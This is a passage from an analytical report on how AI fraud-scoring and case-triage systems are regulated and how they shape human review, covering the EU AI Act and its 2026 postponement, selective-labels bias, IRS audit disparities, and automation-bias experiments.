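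High-risk systems must also record events automatically. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system's operation. But the Act specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist. It does not expressly require a fraud-scoring system to log the details needed to re-examine a flag, such as the threshold and the model version. Six months may also be too short, because a review can last longer, as the Bristol claimant's first one did.

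Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer. It must cover the role the AI system played in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. That could help a claimant who lost her benefit after a flag, because the selection of her case is part of the procedure. The right has several limits:

- It applies to a decision taken "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system. An agency may reply that it based the refusal on the claimant's bank statements, not on the flag.
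- The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. This usually excludes claimants whom the reviewer clears.
- It does not cover systems that the provider has validly exempted under Article 6(3).
- Other EU or national law can restrict it, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right.

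A less well-known duty in Article 26 may help flagged people more. If a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about people, its deployer must tell them that they are subject to it. The duty applies whatever the outcome, so it should cover claimants whom the reviewer clears and those the model never flags. However, the wording does not clearly require an agency to tell a particular person that the system flagged her.

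### What changed in July 2026

The duties on oversight, logs and notice do not yet apply to systems on the Annex III list. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), a regulation of 8 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The lawmakers' reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the postponement also went through faster because the Commission missed its 2 February deadline for guidelines on high-risk systems.

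A public agency that puts a fraud model into service before December 2027 has until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless it significantly changes the model's design. It is unclear whether retraining the model on new data counts as such a change. A private company with an older system need not comply until it significantly changes the design, which gives companies a reason to launch early.

The regulation did not postpone Article 86, which has formally applied since August 2026. The article probably has little effect for now, because the rule that defines which systems are high-risk does not apply until December 2027.

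The most contested change concerned providers that exempt themselves. Under the original Act, a provider relying on Article 6(3) had to document its reasoning and register the system in a public EU database. The Commission proposed to abolish the registration. Parliament and the Council kept it, with the final text calling it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but deleted two items from the database entry. According to EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a paper by several rights groups, these were the reasons for the exemption and the countries where the system is on the market.

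The entry must still describe the system's purpose and state which of the four conditions the provider relies on. Outsiders will be able to learn that a company considers its tool preparatory, but not why. National authorities can demand the full assessment, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. EDRi is right that the change makes it harder for anyone else to find cases worth reporting. The saving seems small, because the provider still has to write the assessment.

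The new Article 4a could also make flags easier to audit. It allows providers and deployers to use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias where this is strictly necessary and no other data would do. This should ease the legal difficulty with bias tests that some Dutch agencies described. The article also covers systems that are not high-risk, so it could help a tax authority as well as a benefits agency. EDRi objects that it will make the use of sensitive data in AI more normal. That is a real drawback, but an agency that knows nothing about its claimants' ethnic origin cannot measure whether it flags one ethnic group too often. The weakness for claimants is that testing remains optional outside the high-risk rules.

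### Other triggers

American federal agencies follow a memo that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. Under the memo, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. A system can meet this definition even if a human oversees it. Whether the definition covers a flag depends on what counts as the action. The model's score is rarely the principal basis for refusing a benefit, but it may be the only basis for opening a review. If opening the review is the action, the agency would have to decide whether a review has a significant effect, much the same question as under Article 22. The memo does not bind the states, so it does not govern how they flag food assistance cases.

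California's privacy regulator chose a narrower test for businesses. Its rules on automated decisions, which companies must follow from January 2027, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing and employment. The rules do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft also covered software that substantially facilitated a human decision, for example by producing a score that was a key factor, but the regulator dropped this after businesses objected to the cost. The final rules therefore cover software that rejects most job applicants before a manager sees them, but not a flag that leads to a genuine review.

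Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, covering AI that was a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a loan or an essential government service. AI output counted if it assisted in making the decision and could change the result. The legislature postponed the law, then replaced it in May 2026. The new law takes effect in January 2027 and covers technology that materially influences such decisions. A score that a loan officer takes into account should meet that test. It is less clear whether a flag that only selects files would, because the reviewer may never consider the flag when she decides.

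Canada's test is the broadest. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal systems that assist or replace an official's judgement. Under the accompanying guidance, these include systems that identify cases for human review or investigation. Departments must publish an impact assessment before using such a system, and the required safeguards increase with the impact level. The immigration department has published assessments for the models that sort visitor visa applications. But the directive is an instruction to departments rather than a statute, so an applicant may struggle to enforce it in court.

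| Rules | Influence required | Is triage covered? | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A listed use, unless the task is "preparatory" or similarly minor; profiling always counts | Yes for benefit fraud scores; generally no for routine tax checks and bank alerts | Risk management, logs, human oversight, notice, explanation of some decisions |
| US federal memo | A "principal basis" for a significant decision or action | Only if the review itself has a significant effect | Testing, impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight, a way to appeal |
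| California privacy rules | Replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | No, if a person genuinely decides the flagged cases | Notice, an opt-out or human appeal, access to information, risk assessment |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Materially influences a consequential decision | Likely if the reviewer uses the score; unclear if it only selects files | Notice, reasons for an adverse decision, correction of data, human review |
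| Canada's directive | Assists or replaces an official's judgement | Yes | Published impact assessment, notice, explanation, recourse |

### Relabelling and the cost of covering everything

A company that sells a tool for rejecting applicants can often turn it into a triage tool by changing the label "reject" to "needs review", adding a human reviewer and describing the product as workload management. Under California's rules, this may remove all the duties. The change is worthwhile if the reviewer really decides, and the rules set a fair standard for that. But the rules give the company no reason to examine whom its software selects. In the EU, the same relabelling should not exempt a listed tool that profiles people, because the exception depends on what the software does with their data.

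New York City's experience suggests that companies use the latitude such wording gives them. Since 2023 the city has required bias audits of hiring software that substantially assists or replaces an employer's discretion, but employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law and how many used no covered tool, and this uncertainty is itself a flaw in how the law defines its coverage. Broad wording does not entirely remove the problem. Canada's immigration department has maintained that the directive does not apply to Chinook because the tool displays information and makes no decisions.

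The case against covering every sorting tool is also strong. A provider of a high-risk system in the EU has to manage risks, check its training data, write technical documentation, run a quality management system and assess the product before selling it. Imposing all this on software that files tenancy agreements would cost money and protect almost nobody. It could also lead agencies to keep slower manual methods, which would harm claimants waiting for payment. Businesses complained about the burden even with the exemption in place, and IAPP reports that more than 110 lobbied for a two-year pause.

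A better test for coverage would be whether the software affects who faces scrutiny or who waits longer. The law would then cover a fraud score, even if the reviewer never saw it, but not a tool that sorts files into folders or detects identical attachments. The EU's profiling exception comes close to this test for the uses on its list, but it leaves out most tax and banking flags. The law could cover those flags too without imposing every high-risk duty. Canada's graduated approach would allow light duties, such as a published description and regular checks for bias, for a tool that causes a day's delay, and stricter duties for one that can stop somebody's income.

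## How selection shapes what reviewers see and what records show

A fraud model can influence reviewers who never see a score, because it determines which files they receive. In the example of 100,000 claims, 3% of all claims are wrong, but the rate is 30% among the 5,000 that the model flags. A reviewer who works through these flagged files for a year will come to expect errors in nearly a third of files. The agency's records are just as lopsided, because they hold no checked results for the other 95,000 claims.

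### What reviewers come to expect

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 study in which the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search images for a target. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. However, people who often see targets tend to raise more false alarms.

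Psychologists explain both results by separating how well someone can tell a target from a harmless item (sensitivity) from how much evidence she wants before she reports one (her criterion). If H is the share of targets she reports, F is the share of harmless items she reports, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, then

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F), and criterion = −½ × (z(H) + z(F)).

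Someone with a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 0.5 catches 69% of targets and raises a false alarm on 7% of harmless items. If her criterion drops to 0, she catches 84% and raises a false alarm on 16%, although she is no better at telling targets from harmless items.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The pooled estimate of this shift is probably too high. Smaller studies reported the largest shifts, which often means that weak results went unpublished, and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 effects that qualified.

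If the effect holds for casework, a reviewer will miss fewer errors in flagged files than in random ones, but will also report more errors that are not there. Part of this is reasonable. Suppose a bank statement shows an unexplained deposit, and such deposits are five times as common in wrong claims as in correct ones. The deposit raises the chance of an error from 3% to 13% in a random file, and from 30% to 68% in a flagged one.

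But that calculation is wrong if the model has already taken the deposit into account. The deposit is then part of the reason the file was selected for review, and a reviewer who treats it as new evidence counts it twice. DWP's reviewers cannot tell when they are doing this because they do not see the flags.

### How far this carries over to casework

The closest thing to a field test comes from breast cancer screening, where only three or four women in every thousand have the disease. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 images in a single session, where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session. The session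 also differed in other ways, since nobody's treatment depended on it. Still, the result suggests that experts also miss more cases when those cases are rare, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

However, an agency reviews files rather than images, and its conditions differ from a laboratory's. Most of the pooled experiments compared a prevalence of 2% to 5% with one of about 50%, whereas the claims example compares 3% with 30%. Caruso and colleagues found that a narrower gap in prevalence went with a smaller shift.

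Feedback matters more, since the shift was considerably larger when the experimenters told people after each image whether they had been right. A benefits reviewer rarely finds out whether she was right. Some of the claimants she refuses will appeal, but she normally never hears about a wrong claim that she clears.

The effect can reverse when people sort ambiguous items into categories without feedback. As clear examples of a category become rarer, people start to include milder ones. Deciding whether two people live as a couple is more like this kind of sorting than like spotting a knife in an X-ray. So a reviewer who sees many blatant errors might judge borderline claims more leniently, which would help people whom the model flagged wrongly.

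The evidence on false alarms is also mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets. Only one worked, which was adding bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also raised false alarms. But *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* reports experiments in which rarer targets led to more misses and no change in false alarms. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* presents a newer theory that people stop concentrating when they seldom find anything. If that is the main cause of misses, a pile with many errors keeps reviewers alert without making them more suspicious.

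Reviewers therefore probably catch more of the errors in flagged files than they would in random ones. There is much weaker evidence that they also find fault with more correct claims, which would be more worrying. The pooled studies tested this on scans, luggage, shapes and letters, not on case files.

### Errors nobody looked for

An agency can calculate precision from its own files, provided the reviewers were right, but recall also depends on errors in claims nobody opened. Reviewers found 1,500 errors in the flagged claims. If the 95,000 unflagged claims contained no errors, 1,500 or 13,500, recall would be 100%, 50% or 10%, and the agency's records would look identical in each case. An analyst who uses only the reviewed files will always calculate recall as 100%, since every error on record came from a flagged claim.

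Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes their main example, bail. A court wants to predict which defendants would miss their hearing or commit another crime if released, but it can observe this only for defendants whom judges released. The judges' past decisions therefore determine which outcomes anyone can study.

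Doctors have known a version of the problem for longer. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces it to 1983 work on verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the definitive test and researchers judge a cheaper test by those patients alone. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that a child welfare agency sees whether a child ends up in foster care only if staff chose to investigate the family.

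Statisticians often correct a lopsided sample by weighting. If claims of a certain type had a one-in-ten chance of review, each reviewed claim of that type counts ten times. Weighting fails when the chance is zero, as it is for every claim below a strict threshold, because reviewed claims of other types can't represent a type that nobody reviews. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that the standard corrections often fail even if the data include everything that influenced the selection. The missing information has to come from reviews of unflagged claims, ideally chosen at random.

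### How old flags produce new ones

The gap in the records does more damage if the agency uses those records to train its next model. Suppose the 100,000 claims come from two groups of equal size with the same error rate, and the model flags group A three times as often as group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Wrong claims | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Claims flagged | 3,750 | 1,250 |
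| Errors found | 1,000 | 500 |
| Errors missed | 500 | 1,000 |
| Recorded errors per 100 claims | 2 | 1 |
| Precision | 27% | 40% |

Group A has twice as many recorded errors per head as group B, though the true rates are equal. Flags on group A are right less often, and this lower precision should make the agency suspicious. If the agency opened some unflagged claims at random, it would find errors about twice as often in group B as in group A. But it does not open them, so it never sees the thousand errors it missed in group B.

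What the new model learns depends on how the developers treat the unflagged claims. If they train it only on reviewed claims, it may learn that flags on group B are more often right. If they include the unflagged claims and label them all correct, which is an easy shortcut, the model learns that claims from group A are twice as risky.

Suppose the retrained model moves 500 flags from B to A. The extra flags in A turn up 75 errors, while the dropped flags in B would have turned up 150. (These numbers are invented, but extra flags usually turn up fewer errors than the first ones did.) The agency now records 1,075 errors in A and 350 in B, so A looks three times as bad as B instead of twice. The agency has found 75 fewer errors in total, yet the new records appear to confirm that concentrating on A was right.

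### When the loop runs away

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out mathematically where such a loop leads. They imagine one police officer and two areas, with an urn that holds a coloured ball for each crime on record. Every day the officer draws a ball, visits the area of that colour and puts the ball back. If he finds a crime, he adds another ball of the same colour. The basic version assumes that

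- he finds crime at the area's true rate,
- the force keeps only a count of crimes, and
- no crime enters the record unless he finds it.

If the two areas have equal crime rates, the long-run share of visits to the first is a random draw from a Beta(a, b) distribution, where a and b are the numbers of balls at the start. This distribution does not depend on the true crime rate. If the urn starts with the 1,000 and 500 errors recorded for groups A and B, the share for A will almost certainly settle within four percentage points of two-thirds. So the original gap never closes, however much data the force collects, but it does not tend to widen either.

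Unequal rates produce a different result. Let x be the first area's current share of the balls, and let p and q be the crime rates in the first and second areas. The first area's expected share of new balls is

xp ÷ (xp + (1 − x)q),

which is greater than x whenever p is greater than q. The area with more crime therefore keeps gaining, and in the long run it gets every visit. This happens even with rates of 10% and 11%, where a proportionate split would be about 48 to 52.

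This can take a very long time, though. With those two rates and 100 recorded crimes in each area at the start, the expected path reaches a two-to-one split only after about 300,000 recorded crimes. A larger difference between the rates produces the split faster. Ensign and colleagues ran simulations over 1,000 days using estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, with old records gradually dropping out. The busier of two areas ended up with all the police, although its proportionate share was 57%. Adding crimes that residents reported weakened the loop but did not remove the error.

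Benefit triage does not match these assumptions, and one difference slows the loop. The imaginary officer finds crime at the same rate however often he visits, but an agency that keeps flagging more claims in one group runs out of suspicious ones. The theorem shows that a system can fail to correct itself even with honest officers and unlimited data, but it does not predict what a particular fraud model will do.

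The remedy that Ensign and colleagues propose also does not transfer neatly. They would discount discoveries by how often the police look. If an officer spends 90% of his days in one area, the force discards 90% of the crimes he finds there. In their model this recovers the true rates. For the two groups of claimants, it amounts to comparing errors per review, which gives 27% for A and 40% for B, so B now looks worse although the groups are still the same. The correction assumes that the crimes the officer sees are typical of each area, but a fraud model picks the most suspicious claims first, so the group with fewer flags tends to have more errors per review.

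### Who gets audited in the United States

The most thorough study of selection in a real agency concerns the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and the 780,000 ordinary audits that followed. It also used 71,878 audits of randomly selected returns from 2010 to 2014, which the IRS conducts for research. These random audits revealed errors on returns that the selection system would have passed over, information that most agencies lack.

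The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from names and neighbourhoods. They calculated the racial gap in two ways. The first weighted each taxpayer's audit status by that probability, and the second measured how steeply audit rates rose with it. Judging from North Carolina voter records, where people state their race, the first method understates the gap and the second overstates it, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates.

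On these estimates, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Most of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up low earnings. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, and the IRS audits claimants more than most people, but that explains only a minor part of the gap. Even among claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers about three to four times as often as others. A program called the Dependent Database selected roughly three-quarters of the audited claimants, without an examiner reviewing the selection.

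The gap remained when the researchers compared people who had underreported similar amounts of tax, so larger errors by Black claimants did not explain it. The researchers therefore simulated other ways of choosing the same number of claimants, first with perfect knowledge of each return and then with a model's predictions.

| What the selection looks for | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
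|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Wrongly claimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Wrongly claimed credits, perfect knowledge | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| All unpaid tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| All unpaid tax, perfect knowledge | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The choice of target greatly affected which taxpayers were selected. A search for wrongly claimed credits mostly finds people who claimed a child they were not entitled to claim, an error that was more common among Black claimants. A search for all unpaid tax mostly finds people who hid so much business income that they seemed poor enough for the credit, and these people were disproportionately not Black. Congress had not required the IRS to prioritize wrongly claimed credits over other unpaid tax.

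Prediction errors widened the gap. If the IRS searched for wrongly claimed credits with perfect knowledge, it would audit Black claimants at nearly twice the rate of others, but the predictive model raised this to 2.6 times. One likely reason is that the birth records the IRS uses to check family ties more often lack the father's details for children on Black taxpayers' returns.

The choice of target also affected the cost of auditing. An audit cost the IRS about $23 for an ordinary credit claim and $370 for one with substantial business income. Changing the target while keeping the number of audits fixed would have raised costs nearly tenfold, though the extra unpaid tax found would have exceeded the extra cost. An agency that judges its staff by the number of audits they complete has a strong incentive to prefer the cheaper ones.

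The IRS keeps its model confidential, so Elzayn and colleagues could publish results only for imitations of it. The imitation that looked for wrongly claimed credits came close to the real audit rates, which makes their explanation convincing. They found comparable gaps in other tax years between 2010 and 2018, which suggests a steady bias from the choice of target and uneven data rather than a runaway feedback loop.

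Feedback could occur in IRS audits. The IRS conducts most audits of credit claimants by post and normally disallows the credit if the taxpayer does not reply. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by Congress's watchdog, explains that the IRS counts such a case as a successful audit and uses past results to plan new audits. IRS research found that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. The agency may therefore be directing audits towards people who do not answer letters, some of whom were entitled to the credit. GAO recommended calculating the success rate without these cases, and the IRS agreed.

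### What the tax agency did next

The IRS (2023) accepted the study's general findings in a letter to the Senate. It promised far fewer postal audits of credit claims, changed how its risk score used information about where children live, and announced trials of two other selection methods. Werfel (2023), as head of the agency, added in *Prepared Remarks* that it would use estimates of race only to study past audits, never to select taxpayers.

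TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax, found that the division handling most audits of credit claimants started about 87,000 that year, down 53% from 184,000. This spares many people an audit but does not by itself make the selection fairer. If the IRS halved both rates in the first row of the table, the gap would shrink from about 2 percentage points to 1, but Black claimants would still face nearly three times the risk.

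It is unclear whether the new scoring model changed that ratio. TIGTA reported in May 2025 that the IRS had done a preliminary analysis but did not want to publish findings until most of the audits had closed. The IRS had set no target for reducing the disparity, although it agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year. One of the trials was testing the study's suggestion to focus audits on larger business claims.

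In January 2025 the new administration put the staff of the Treasury's Equity Hub on leave as it ended federal diversity programmes. Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Effort to End Racial Bias Threatened by Trump DEI Mandate* (2025) judged that this had probably stalled the work on audits.

### Whether people select any better

Tax inspectors have always examined suspicious returns, never learned about the errors they passed over, and gone back to wherever they last found something. An agency can fairly reply that its model inherited these faults. The American case partly supports this reply, because people at the IRS chose the target that produced much of the gap.

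An inspector with a prejudice against market traders affects only the returns she reviews, but a risk score that overrates some detail of a claim does so for every claimant in the country who shares that detail. The score repeats the error the next year, and no colleague with different habits will balance it out.

Such differences between people are also useful to researchers. For example, an office might assign files at random to two inspectors. One opens 5% of her files and finds errors in 1.5% of all the files she was given. The other opens 20% and finds errors in 2.4%. Since their files were alike, the first inspector must have missed errors in at least about 0.9% of hers. In 2018, Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient and strict bail judges in New York this way. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops the general method. It usually gives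 a range for the number of missed cases, and gives an exact figure only under strong assumptions. Researchers can't make this comparison when a single model applies one fixed threshold.

Human selection is also harder to study because people act on things they do not write down. A judge sees how a defendant behaves in court, as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes, but a researcher has only the file. A model uses only recorded data, so an agency that keeps the data and the model can run it again years later with a different threshold or target, which it could not do with the examiners who sorted returns in 2014.

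Rerunning the model shows whom it would have flagged, but not whether those flags would have been right. Elzayn and colleagues needed the random audits to determine that. DWP has no equivalent for advances, so researchers could not repeat the American study there even if the department gave them the model.

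## How reviewers respond when they know a case was flagged

Unlike the DWP staff who check requests for advances, many reviewers know that software picked the file. Knowing this might make a reviewer read the file more carefully, but it might also convince her that something is wrong before she has read it.

### Automation bias and its two errors

Much of the research on automation bias concerns pilots, who sometimes rely on automated cues in the cockpit instead of looking for information themselves. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe two errors that result:

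- In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong output and overlooks the evidence against it. For example, a reviewer refuses a sound claim because the system flagged it.
- In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not point it out. A reviewer might pass an unflagged claim that contains an obvious mistake, or check the earnings that her screen highlights and not notice that the agency has underpaid the claimant's rent.

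People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject advice that is right.

A reviewer can go along with a wrong flag for other reasons. Suppose she refuses a valid claim that the software gave a risk score of 80. If she trusted the software over the claimant's bank statements, that is automation bias. If she started from 80 and did not adjust far enough, that is anchoring, and she would have done the same if a colleague had written the number on the file. She may have had ten minutes for a file that needed forty. Or she may have believed the claimant but refused because nobody would blame her for rejecting a flagged claim, whereas clearing one that proved fraudulent could damage her career. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, expect child protection agencies to investigate too many families for a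 similar reason, since a missed case can end in a child's death and bad publicity.

These causes need different remedies. Training may correct misplaced trust, but it doesn't help a reviewer who has no time to read the file. Accountability can help, because people who expect to answer for their decisions examine them more thoroughly and depend less on automation, according to *Computer Says No* (2021). But if a reviewer has to answer only for the fraud she misses, she may simply refuse more claims.

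Some deference is also reasonable. In the example of 100,000 claims, a flagged claim is ten times as likely to be wrong as one picked at random, so only the deference beyond what the flag justifies is a bias. To separate all these influences and the prevalence effect, an agency needs an experiment that varies what reviewers see, because its case files are not enough.

### What deference does to the findings

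Of the 5,000 flagged claims in the example, 1,500 are wrong and 3,500 are sound. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of the wrong claims and wrongly find fault with 10% of the sound ones. They make 1,350 correct findings and 350 false ones, so 21% of the people they find at fault have done nothing wrong. If deference to the flag leads them to wrongly find fault with 30% of the sound claims instead, the false findings triple to 1,050, or 44% of all findings of fault.

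| Sound claims wrongly confirmed | False findings | All findings | Share of findings that are false | Share of flags confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 350 | 1,700 | 21% | 34% |
| 20% | 700 | 2,050 | 34% | 41% |
| 30% | 1,050 | 2,400 | 44% | 48% |

If p is the model's precision, H the share of wrong claims that reviewers catch and F the share of sound claims that they wrongly confirm, then

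share of findings that are false = F(1 − p) ÷ (F(1 − p) + Hp).

Deference therefore does more harm when precision is low. At 15% precision, even careful reviewers would be wrong in 39% of their findings, and deferential reviewers in 65%.

The agency would probably not notice the problem in its own statistics. As reviewers become more deferential, the share of flags they confirm rises from 34% to 48%, although only 30% of the flagged claims are wrong. An agency that counts a confirmed flag as a correct one, as DWP does in its fairness assessment of advances, would conclude that its model had improved. Even reviewers who defer a great deal would still clear more than half of all flagged claims, so that figure would not prove their independence.

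The error rates in this example are invented. Work on fraud review warns about how examiners respond to flags more often than it measures their responses. *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026) argues that examiners may rely too much on a risk score or look for the kinds of fraud they already know, and that agencies should test how staff use their tools as well as whether the model is accurate. The main experiments come from other fields, including hiring, medicine and child protection.

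### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, published three experiments from the Netherlands in 2023. Participants judged teachers after seeing a prediction of the teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others. In the first experiment, the 605 participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

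This comparison is a good way to distinguish trust in software from a general willingness to take advice. It cannot show that people gave the advice the right weight, because both groups may have deferred too much. A claimant still loses money to a wrong flag even if the reviewer would have made the same mistake on a colleague's tip.

The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to an often negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, and it was about equally strong for algorithmic and human advice.

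Selective adherence can make a fair model's results unfair. Suppose a model flags sound claims from two ethnic groups at the same rate, but reviewers wrongly confirm 10% of those flags for one group and 20% for the other. People in the second group are then twice as likely to suffer a false finding, and a bias test that examined only the flags would not detect this difference.

The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers suggest had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but officials differ from the public in other ways too, and nobody knows how long such alertness lasts.

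*'Just like I thought'* reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a mock system for predicting crime. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and adding explanations made no difference to their trust. Officers who behave this way will reject some faulty advice, but they will also reject good advice that contradicts a prejudice. Some organisations described the same tendency when the Dutch data protection authority consulted on human intervention in 2025. According to the trade publication PPC Land, they said that assessors follow the algorithm for certain groups and use their own judgement for others.

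A 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some used a system that discriminated, while others used one programmed to be fair, and they were equally likely to follow either. Their oversight did not prevent discrimination when the system was biased, and their own biases still affected their choices when it was fair. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and their answers suggested that they needed guidance on when to override a recommendation.

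This result is worrying for triage because biased selection is hard to see in a single file. A reviewer can tell that a particular claim is sound, but to notice that the model sends her too many sound claims from one group, she would have to keep count over months and know how many claims the group makes.

### What clinicians did when the software abstained

The clearest measurement of both errors comes from medicine. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians in nine American states to treat patients on paper. The 45 cases came from real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. A patient may have any combination of these, and each has its own standard treatment, so the clinicians made three decisions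 per patient. The researchers could check these decisions against diagnoses that several doctors had made from the full records.

Each clinician worked through nine cases, the first three without AI. For the other six, a model scored the likelihood of each cause from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score, including the wrong ones, and 134 to use a version that replaced its wrong predictions and a few correct ones with a message that the model deferred to the clinician. Before starting, the second group had to confirm they understood that, when this message appeared, the model might or might not have predicted the condition and they should make their own assessment.

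The results below cover only the predictions that the researchers had singled out as potentially harmful, nearly all of which were wrong.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated when the patient did not need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Left untreated when the patient needed it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong predictions led clinicians to give more unnecessary treatments (commission errors) and miss more necessary ones. Withholding these predictions eliminated nearly all of the extra unnecessary treatments but none of the extra missed ones. Overall accuracy partly recovered, to a level that did not differ significantly from that of clinicians working without AI.

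So clinicians who knew that the software had abstained behaved differently from clinicians who had no software. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some of them took the abstention as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that it did not mean this. Alternatively, the causes that the software did score may have come to mind more easily. Clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the software abstained.

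Clinicians with less training, or no experience with decision support tools, seemed to be affected more. Wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points among physicians and by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who train for less time. When the software abstained, the share of necessary treatments that clinicians missed was higher than without AI, by 13 points among those who had never used a decision support tool and by 2 points among those who had. The study was too small to test these differences formally, and the clinicians with AI experience were also more likely to be older, male and physicians.

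The study's nearest equivalent to a sound claim that gets flagged is a patient whom the software wrongly scored as ill. Clinicians treated 15 percentage points more of these patients when they saw the score. If benefits reviewers would otherwise wrongly find against 10% of sound claims, and flags raised that share by the same amount, to 25%, then 875 of their 2,225 findings (39%) would be false.

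The rise in missed treatments suggests that a reviewer who opens an unflagged case, say as part of a random sample, may assume there is little to find if she knows the model passed it. If reviewers opened every unflagged claim in the example, they would find 1,035 of the 1,500 errors if they missed 31%, but only 870 if they missed 42%. The agency would then think its model had missed fewer errors than it had.

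A missing flag might reassure people more than an abstention does, because a model that passes a claim has rated it low-risk, while the software in the experiment gave no rating for the conditions it left out.

This evidence is indirect, however. The clinicians filled in an online survey, their mistakes could not harm patients, and they had little time to get used to the tool. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions the software should withhold, and no agency has that information in advance. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain some of the decline, although not the difference between the two AI groups. A flag proposes no outcome, so it gives a reviewer less to defer to than a diagnosis does.

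### Child protection workers and real families

The best evidence from real casework comes from child protection. American agencies receive far more reports of suspected abuse and neglect than they can investigate, so staff have to decide, often within minutes, which families to visit. Several agencies give them a risk score from 1 to 20 that a model calculates from past records. The model does not use the new allegation, which only the staff can assess.

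De-Arteaga and colleagues studied the effects of a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which created an experiment that would have been unethical to plan. After the county introduced its tool in August 2016, some of the data reached the model incorrectly, and staff saw scores that were too high or too low. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared them with those staff had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017 on which staff had a real choice.

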